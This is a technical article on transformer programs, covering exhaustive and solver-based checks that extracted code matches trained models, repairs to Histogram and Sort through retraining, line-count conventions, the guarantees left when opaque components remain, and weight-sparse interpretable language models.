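A program's structure can sometimes make a full check much smaller. The hand-written Histogram program has one numerical head that counts equal tokens, so the order of the tokens can't affect its counts, and a full check would only need to cover each combination of counts once. For 16 symbols and up to 15 values, there are about 300 million combinations, which would take five minutes to check instead of 39,000 years. Trained programs usually also have categorical heads, which depend on order because they select the nearest match, so this shortcut would not work for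 those programs without further analysis.

### Searching for errors with a solver

The alternative to running every input is to describe the program and its task as logical constraints. Lee and colleagues did this with Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. An existing tool rebuilds the hard model from its weights and translates each operation into such conditions. For one position of a seven-value Histogram input, a simplified version would be:

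```
t1, ..., t7 are symbols from 0 to 5
count  = how many of t1, ..., t7 equal t1
answer = the program's answer at position 1
answer ≠ count
```

If Z3 finds symbols that satisfy all four lines, they form a candidate counterexample. The researchers accept it only if the extracted Python program also gives a wrong answer on that input. Otherwise, the tool excludes the candidate and searches again, up to twenty times. If it runs out of attempts or time, the result is inconclusive.

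This replay matters because small differences between the constraints and the program can change an answer. In one frequency-ranking program, two answers scored 13.77100 and 13.76628. Constraints that rounded scores to two decimal places would make both 13.77 and might give the wrong one as the program's answer.

When the solver proves that no counterexample exists, there is nothing to replay, and the proof is only as reliable as the constraints and the specification. For frequency ranking, the tool's specification required every distinct symbol to appear and the counts never to increase along the ranking, but it left out the rule for ties. For the input 0, 1, 1, 2, the correct ranking is 1, 0, 2, because 0 appears before 2 in the input, but a program that returned 1, 2, 0 would also pass.

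The solver also became slow at short lengths. For a Double histogram program, the check took 5,923 seconds (almost 100 minutes) at total length seven, which includes the start marker. At length eight it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 strings of that length and found no errors. The model had trained on strings of up to eight values plus the start marker, but the 1.68 million strings with eight values remained unchecked.

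These times don't show how fast solving time grows with length, and Lee and colleagues do not infer a general law from them. There are 46,656 strings at length seven, so the solver spent about an eighth of a second on each. At that rate, length eight would have taken almost ten hours, so the solver would have exceeded the eight-hour limit even if solving time grew only in proportion to the number of strings. It could also have grown much faster. A solver that takes this long per string has no advantage over running the program on every input.

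A solver can be more useful for finding an error than for proving that none exists. It found errors in bracket programs at total length 16, but failed to finish on Double histogram at length 8. It also reached its time limit on a six-layer program for two bracket types, even though that program fails on about one in 29 ordinary test strings. Among the best programs for the nine tasks, including retrained ones, checks found errors in six. The other three, Histogram, Sort and Double histogram, passed on short inputs.

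Some programs in simpler languages can be checked for inputs of every length. In C-RASP, a program can recognise balanced brackets with four rules: count the opening brackets, count the closing brackets, note a violation if the closing count ever exceeds the opening count, and accept if there was no violation and the counts are equal. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* translates such programs into Lustre, a language for processing endless streams of data, which existing checkers can analyse. These checkers can establish that two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark.

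No method can check every C-RASP program, because the general problem is undecidable. The programs that were checked came from researchers or from a search over examples, and none came from a trained network. The four rules include a "less than" comparison between two counts, which a transformer program must express through tables or classifier weights. The short checking times are therefore weak evidence about programs with thousands of learned rules.

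### A repair that worked: Histogram

The best Histogram program had 100% sequence accuracy on its test set, but the solver search led to an input it got wrong. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered 6 at every position. As described earlier, this program counted correctly but could not output 7, because its classifier's weight file had columns only for the answers in the training data, 1 to 6.

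To see how common such errors were, Lee and colleagues took a model with the same dimensions but a different starting point and ran it on all 335,922 strings. It failed on 42 of them:

| Most copies of one symbol | Possible strings | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

The missing answer explains only the errors in the last row, because the classifier already had a column for 6. The other 36 errors probably occurred because high counts were rare in the training data. A test could easily miss all 42 errors, since 2,000 strings drawn at random from all possible strings would include none of them about 78% of the time.

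Lee and colleagues then retrained the whole model with 45% of the examples constructed to include more high counts. In 60% of these constructed examples, all the values were identical, and in the rest, one value filled at least half of the positions. After retraining, models from all five starting points answered all 335,922 strings correctly.

The retrained program still doesn't simply output its count. It also uses the sum of counts described earlier, which is 49 for seven copies of 4. The classifier then scores the possible answers as follows:

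| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count of 7 favours the answer 6, and the larger sum reverses this. A reader of the code would struggle to recognise this as a correct way to count to seven. Confidence that it works comes from running the code on every string rather than from understanding the rule.

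### A repair that mostly failed: Sort

The best Sort program also had a perfect test score and a similar error. It turned six copies of 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, so it changed a value instead of putting it in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues tried six mixes of training data, each from five starting points. They ran every resulting model on all 19,530 possible strings:

| Training data | Average number of wrong strings | Range across five runs |
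|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random strings | 11.0 | 4 to 20 |
| 15% high counts | 101.4 | 31 to 262 |
| 30% high counts | 229.8 | 16 to 579 |
| 45% high counts | 47.8 | 33 to 76 |
| 30% strings resembling the remaining errors | 33.6 | 13 to 67 |
| 30% difficult strings, with varied ordinary strings kept | 15.0 | 0 to 68 |
| 50% difficult strings, with varied ordinary strings kept | 11.6 | 1 to 22 |

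In every run, the mix with 45% high counts fixed all five strings made of six identical symbols, but it caused more errors on other strings. Lee and colleagues suspected that repeated difficult examples had displaced other useful strings, so they kept a varied set of ordinary strings in the last two mixes. One run with these mixes was the only one of the 30 to make no errors, but its mix averaged more errors than ordinary training. The same starting point produced 14 errors when the share of difficult strings rose to 50%. The error-free run shows that a correct model exists at this size, but it doesn't show that the method reliably finds one.

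Sort may differ from Histogram because of how the errors are distributed. All 42 Histogram errors shared a simple feature, so adding examples with that feature could remove them together. For Sort, fixing one kind of string affected other kinds.

Full checking was needed to identify the successful run. The other four models trained on the same mix made 1, 2, 4 and 68 errors. A random test of 2,000 different strings would miss a single faulty string about 90% of the time. At sizes where nobody can run every string, a model with one error would usually look as good as a correct one.

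### How researchers count lines

Program length is the usual measure of how much there is to read, but published figures use different definitions. Friedman and colleagues count lines of Python after an automatic formatter has limited each line to 88 characters, and they include the basic library functions. Lai-Dang and colleagues also call their measure "lines of code", but they count active rules and operations, such as conditions, return statements and calls to attention functions. The table shows the results for one bracket type:

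| Program | What is counted | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before pruning | formatted lines | 9,975 |
| 2023, after pruning | formatted lines | 892 |
| 2025, ordinary transformer program | active rules and operations | 1,297 |
| 2025, adaptive transformer program | active rules and operations | 1,086 |

The 2025 method shortened the program by 16% compared with its own baseline. The adaptive program and the 2023 one were measured differently, so the figures 892 and 1,086 don't show that the adaptive program is longer. For example, the formatter may spread a condition that lists fifty values over several lines, while the 2025 measure counts it once.

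The 2025 definition is also hard to apply exactly. In their worked examples, Lai-Dang and colleagues count seven lines both for a predicate with four branches and for one with three. If each branch takes two lines, a condition and a return statement, as in the printed code, the counts should be eight and six.

For language programs, this measure leaves out much of what a reader would have to understand. It counts the operations that look up classifier weights but not the weights themselves, and the embedding table is not in its list of components. The best 2023 name-labelling program has 40,000 entries in its embedding table and 6,624 classifier weights.

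A shorter program isn't necessarily easier to understand. One head in an adaptive program uses few branches to send positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 to position 6, but its purpose is unclear. A head that copies the previous token is easier to understand despite its many branches, because they follow an obvious rule.

### Reading a program of 2,000 lines

Lee and colleagues examined two frequency-ranking programs in detail, one from before and one from after changes to the training data. They have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including blank lines and comments but not the classifier weights. Each program has four layers, and each layer has 16 heads and eight feed-forward layers, for a total of 96 learned components.

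The later program had seen more ties in training, but it still failed on the input traced earlier, 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. It returned 4, 1, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. A head had correctly counted two copies of 3, but the classifier used this count against the right answer for second place:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 3 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 |
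| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

This trace explains one wrong answer at one position, but it doesn't show why training gave the count a negative weight for 3 or whether that weight helps on other inputs. The count can also reach the classifier indirectly, through later heads and tables, and a different input may follow different branches. Setting the weight to zero would leave the indirect effects in place and might break answers that are now right. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program.

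Ordinary programming tools help with this kind of tracing. Friedman and colleagues used a Python debugger on a Sort program and found two heads that together carry a symbol from an early position to later ones and a symbol from a late position to earlier ones. But a debugger follows one input at a time, so it can't by itself establish what the program does on all other inputs.

Friedman and colleagues suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of individually understandable features instead of single algorithms. This helps explain, for example, why a word after "at" is more likely to get a location label. It works less well for frequency ranking, where each count may be easy to understand but the answer depends on how dozens of them add up. Friedman and colleagues also propose analysing the code automatically and training models to produce more readable programs, while Lai-Dang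 and colleagues suggest simplifying, summarising or visualising the programs. A simplified version would need its own equivalence check, because the original guarantee covers only the code that the extraction script wrote.

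## What opaque components do to the guarantees

Leaving part of the network as it is would also keep a large program short. The code could use readable rules for most steps and call an opaque component for the rest. An opaque component is a part of the model that runs as trained and that nobody has rewritten as rules or a table. It could be, for example, a neural network that reads a whole sentence and returns one of 32 categories. The guarantees that still hold for the program depend on how the code uses that component.

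### Four guarantees

Code can match a network in four senses:

| Guarantee | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality on every permitted input | the script leaves out no case when it writes the code | code extracted from a hard model |
| Equality on an enumerated domain | someone runs both versions on every input in a stated set | a comparison on all 19,530 short Sort strings |
| Agreement on samples | someone runs both versions on some inputs | a comparison on 2,000 random strings |
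| Known variables only | fixed gates determine what a component reads and writes | a network that reads the current and previous word |

The first guarantee needs no test runs. The second holds only within its domain, so it doesn't cover a string even one symbol longer than the domain allows. The last holds for every input, but it can't be used to work out what a component computes. If a component reads only two variables, changing any other variable cannot change its output.

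A program with an opaque component can still meet the first guarantee. If the Python code calls the same trained network with the same weights, the program gives the same answers as the hard model. But exact equivalence is only useful to a reader if the code is readable. A script that loads an entire language model and runs it is exactly equivalent to that model, but a reader learns nothing from it about how the model works.

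| What the code does with the component | Every permitted input | Enumerated domain | Samples | Known variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with a complete table | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Calls the trained network | yes, but without explaining it | yes, but without explaining it | yes | only if gates limit what it reads |
| Replaces it with fitted rules | only with a separate proof | only if someone can run every input | yes | only if gates limit what it reads |

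Even if fitted rules match a component on nearly all sampled calls, a program that calls the component many times may often hit a mismatch. Suppose the rules match in 99% of calls, and the program calls the component once at each of a sentence's 32 positions. If the mismatches are independent, all 32 calls match in only about 72% of sentences.

### The original design is already mixed

Transformer programs have always contained some ordinary neural-network parts. The feed-forward layers in Friedman and colleagues' programs calculate with real numbers, but each layer passes on only the category with the highest score, so a lookup table can reproduce it exactly. If a layer scores category 7 at 2.31 and category 2 at 2.29 for some pair of inputs, the table lists 7 for that pair, regardless of the narrow margin.

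The word embeddings start from GloVe vectors, which come from a separate training process that isn't part of the program. This doesn't affect equivalence either, because the finished embedding table is complete however it was trained. But the table doesn't show why "when" and "date" have the same values.

The final classifier is different because it keeps its real-valued weights. In the best name-labelling model, it takes 23 variables with 32 possible values each. That gives about 4 × 10³⁴ combinations, too many for any script to write out as a table. The extraction script copies the weights instead.

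Copying preserves equality except for rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two answers have nearly the same score, the network and the code could choose differently. This should be rare. Even the close scores in the ranking program described earlier, 13.77100 and 13.76628, differ by about 5,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size.

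Lee and colleagues still score the soft model, the hard model and the Python program separately, because they do not assume the three give the same answers. The soft model's answers often differ from those of the other two, and a bug in the script or a badly rounded weight file could make the program's answers differ from the hard model's.

### What a reader can learn from the classifier

The classifier's weights are real numbers, but it is much easier to analyse than a typical neural network because it only adds up a separate contribution from each variable. To find out how their program distinguishes locations from organisations, Friedman and colleagues ranked the variables' values by the difference between their weights for the two labels. Many of the largest differences were for the word itself, but some were for values that attention heads had copied from neighbouring words.

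Because the contributions are separate, a reader can also prove some statements about all inputs. Suppose a small program has three variables, and the previous word has a value that favours locations. The table shows the lead that each variable can give "location" over "organisation":

| Variable | Smallest lead | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word, with the given value | 4 | 4 |
| Current word, with any value | −2 | 3 |
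| Position, with any value | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 8 |

The total is always positive, so "location" scores higher than "organisation" whenever the previous word has this value. For the name-labelling model, such a proof would need at most 736 differences for each pair of labels instead of 4 × 10³⁴ runs. The method won't always settle the question, because a negative total could come from a combination of values that never occurs.

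The classifier is real-valued, but it isn't opaque in the way a deep network is, because a reader can trace its sums back to named variables. The reader still can't tell from the classifier why a weight has a particular size, and must understand the variables before the sums mean anything.

### When a component fits in a table

A script can turn any component into an exact table by querying it on all possible inputs. The size of the component affects only how long each query takes. A network with a billion parameters that reads two variables with 32 values each is equivalent to a table with 1,024 rows. What the component reads matters far more:

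| Input of the component | Possible inputs | Time at 1,000 queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables with 32 values each | 1,024 | 1 second |
| Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 100 million | 28 hours |
| A sentence of 30 words | 10¹²⁰ | far longer than the age of the universe |

This works only if the component always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its words at random, or that stores earlier sentences, meets this condition only if the random numbers or the stored sentences also count as inputs.

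If a component takes two words as input, a script could save time by querying it only on pairs that occur in the training data. At 30 words each, the 14,041 training sentences for name labelling contain at most about 420,000 pairs of neighbouring words, or 0.4% of the 100 million possible pairs. A table of the component's outputs would match it exactly on these pairs. New articles contain other pairs, and for those the code would have to call the network or return a default.

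The behavior of a component that reads whole sentences can still be written out as a table if the component reads one word at a time and stores very little between words. Suppose it keeps a single variable with 32 values and updates it after each word. The next value depends only on the current value and the new word, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 cases. Testing them all at 1,000 queries per second takes a little over five minutes. A script could then use the table to reproduce the component's output for a sentence of any length. But after each word, the component would have to compress everything it had read into one of 32 values.

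### How much an opaque component can pass on

An opaque component that writes one variable with 32 values passes on at most five bits. If two sentences produce the same value, no later step that reads only this variable can distinguish them.

A real number can carry as much information as its numerical precision allows. If every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 has a four-digit number, the single number 0.041200079981 can encode words 0412, 0007 and 9981. A standard 64-bit number has room for three words in this form, and a later component could unpack them. Training is unlikely to find such a tidy code, but a real-valued output doesn't prevent a messier one. A reader who knows that one network passes a real number to another therefore knows little about how much information it passes.

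A categorical output also allows proofs that don't depend on how the opaque component works. Suppose the code labels a word as a location only if the component returns 3 or 9. A reader can confirm this for every possible sentence by checking the component's 32 possible outputs, and a solver would also have to check only those outputs instead of 10¹²⁰ inputs. The reader still wouldn't know which sentences make the component return 3. Someone could look at examples and decide that 3 means "place name", but that description would hold only for those examples.

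The five-bit limit applies to one output at one position. If the component writes a value at each of 32 positions, a program could combine them into 160 bits. A 30-word sentence from this vocabulary contains about 399 bits, so the component could still pass on a large part of that information.

### Uncertainty-aware attention

Lai-Dang and colleagues placed a small neural network inside the attention heads themselves. Their uncertainty-aware attention combines a rule-based head, which follows a predicate, with a score-based head, which gives each pair of query and key a real number. The network sets a gate g between 0 and 1:

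```
attention = g × rule + (1 − g) × score
```

Suppose the rule selects position 2, while the scores favour position 1:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Blend with g = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Blend with g = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

If the head then selects the position with the highest weight, it follows the rule at g = 0.8 but not at g = 0.3, so code that contains only the rule would be right only in the first case. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the head always follows the rule when g is above 0.5. Below that, the result depends on the scores.

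The gate reads only one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 if they are identical and can reach about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. One set contains the rule's attention weights. The other is a reference that starts out even across all positions and moves towards the position the rule selects as the temperature falls. With eight positions, the published formulas give these values:

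| Rule's attention | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All on one position | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Even across eight positions | 0 | 0.49 |

Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a high divergence as a sign of uncertainty, so the gate should rely more on the scores when divergence is high. By their own formulas, high divergence indicates uncertainty only late in training, because at the start the least uncertain head has the highest divergence.

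By the end, a head that has settled on one position gives the gate nearly the same number for every input, so the gate barely changes. If the rule spreads its weight evenly over several matches, the divergence depends only on the number of matches and positions. A script could therefore write out the gate as a short table. Each score depends on a query value and a key value, so at k = 8 the script could also list all 64 scores. Exact extraction looks possible for this design, but it would make the programs longer.

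The appendix describes no such step. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that predicates and score functions are extracted in much the same way, and that the main change is in how people interpret the resulting program. The code they print for Double histogram consists of predicates and calls to `select_closest`, the library function that finds the nearest match. Their definition of program length does not count a gate or scores. They also do not report how often the network and the code give the same answer. The published description therefore does not establish that these programs are exactly equivalent to the network. They would be if the rule always determined the result, or if the complete programs included the gate and the scores.

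This also affects how to read their results. They compared rules alone, scores alone and the blend on eight tasks. These are three of them:

| Task | Rules: accuracy (%) | Rules: lines | Scores: accuracy (%) | Scores: lines | Blend: accuracy (%) | Blend: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 586 | 79.68 | 927 | 91.81 | 513 |
| Most frequent | 76.44 | 1,334 | 74.15 | 962 | 80.80 | 894 |
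| Two bracket types | 97.98 | 1,316 | 98.49 | 1,568 | 98.14 | 1,065 |

The figures for the blend are the same as those for the full method with all three changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the gate. On the Most frequent task, uncertainty-aware attention alone added less than one point. If the code leaves out the gate and the scores, the line counts for the blend also understate how much the network does.

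The formulas that *Weights to Code* fits by symbolic regression approximate the network, so they offer only agreement on samples. For a task with few inputs, anyone could test for equality on an enumerated domain by running the network and the formula on every input and comparing their outputs after rounding. This is easy for the parity of two bits, which has only four input pairs, but impractical for two arbitrary 32-bit numbers, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

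### Weight-sparse language models

Another approach sets most of the weights to zero and leaves the rest real-valued. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

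To test whether this makes the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and connections that can do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

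The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type. The circuit is about as readable as a short transformer program, even though it comes from a model that predicts general Python code. However, the researchers needed roughly a day of work to interpret each circuit, and they had chosen the three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

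The guarantees are also weaker. A zero weight means that one part has no direct connection to another on any input, so weight-sparse models offer the guarantee of known variables down to single neurons. Their circuits, however, offer only agreement on samples. Gao and colleagues accept a circuit once its average loss on a task falls to 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the circuit gives the right continuation a geometric mean probability of about 86%, so its outputs need not match the full model's exactly.

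A circuit's parts can also behave differently outside its task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across the training text.

Incomplete guarantees can still support useful predictions. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If every opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets give 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.02 after a hundred. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would get the nesting depth wrong in long lists, and the full model did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The counting heads of a transformer program add up matches instead of averaging them, so they would not have this weakness.

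Weight-sparse models are much larger than transformer programs, but they are also hard to scale. Gao and colleagues report that models with more total weights perform better at the same level of interpretability. However, it remains difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

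Researchers have also tried to connect a weight-sparse model to an existing dense model, in which almost all weights are nonzero. Before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, a learned translator called a bridge converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalises any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. The results are preliminary. Even a perfect score in such tests would show only that the predictions agree on the sampled inputs, and the bridges are additional real-valued components that someone would have to understand.

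*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits, partly because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models, including the language model Pythia-70m. But explaining weights one at a time does not establish what they compute together. The ranking programs showed this on a much smaller scale when they gave wrong answers even though their counts were correct.

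### For and against a hybrid

The argument for combining rules with an opaque component is that language is difficult. Recognising names requires many separate facts about words, which large neural networks are good at learning. But some requirements on the output are simple rules, which a program could enforce for every input.

In name labelling, for example, the label "later word of a person's name" should appear only directly after another word labelled as part of a person's name. Suppose an opaque component reads the whole sentence and proposes one of 32 categories for each word. An attention head then copies the previous word's category, and a lookup table takes both categories as input. If the proposed category is "later word of a person's name" but the previous word's category is not part of a person's name, the table changes the label to "first word of a person's name". A reader can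 check all 1,024 rows of the table. If the program outputs the table's result, no sentence can produce a label sequence that breaks the rule, even if the component is badly wrong about which words are people's names.

A hybrid also narrows the search for errors. If the component returned a sensible category but the final label is wrong, the error is in the readable part, where a debugger can find it. Because the rest of the program depends only on the 32 categories, someone could replace the component with a better one without rewriting the rules.

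The opaque component may compute the answer by itself, leaving the rules only to clean it up. Choosing among nine labels takes only about 3.2 bits, so a variable with 32 values, or five bits, can hold the finished answer. The rules could still guarantee that the labels are in a valid order, but a reader couldn't tell from them why the program took "Paris" for a person instead of a city. Limiting the component's output to five bits prevents this only for tasks whose answers need more than five bits, such as predicting the next word.

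Training would probably shift more of the computation into the opaque components. In the Reverse case study, the small feed-forward network learned its part easily, while the attention heads often failed to learn their gates and predicates. If a flexible network and discrete rules are trained together, the network is likely to solve the task first and leave the rules little to learn. This is an inference from one task, and neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lai-Dang and colleagues tested a program with a large opaque part.

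Researchers could measure how much the rules contribute by training a simple classifier on the component's output alone. If it does nearly as well as the whole program, the rules explain little of the program's accuracy. They could also limit the component to reading one or two words at a time, so that it can be converted to a table and attention heads with readable rules have to combine information across the sentence. This restores exact equivalence with readable code, but it depends on training those attention heads, which failed on Reverse.
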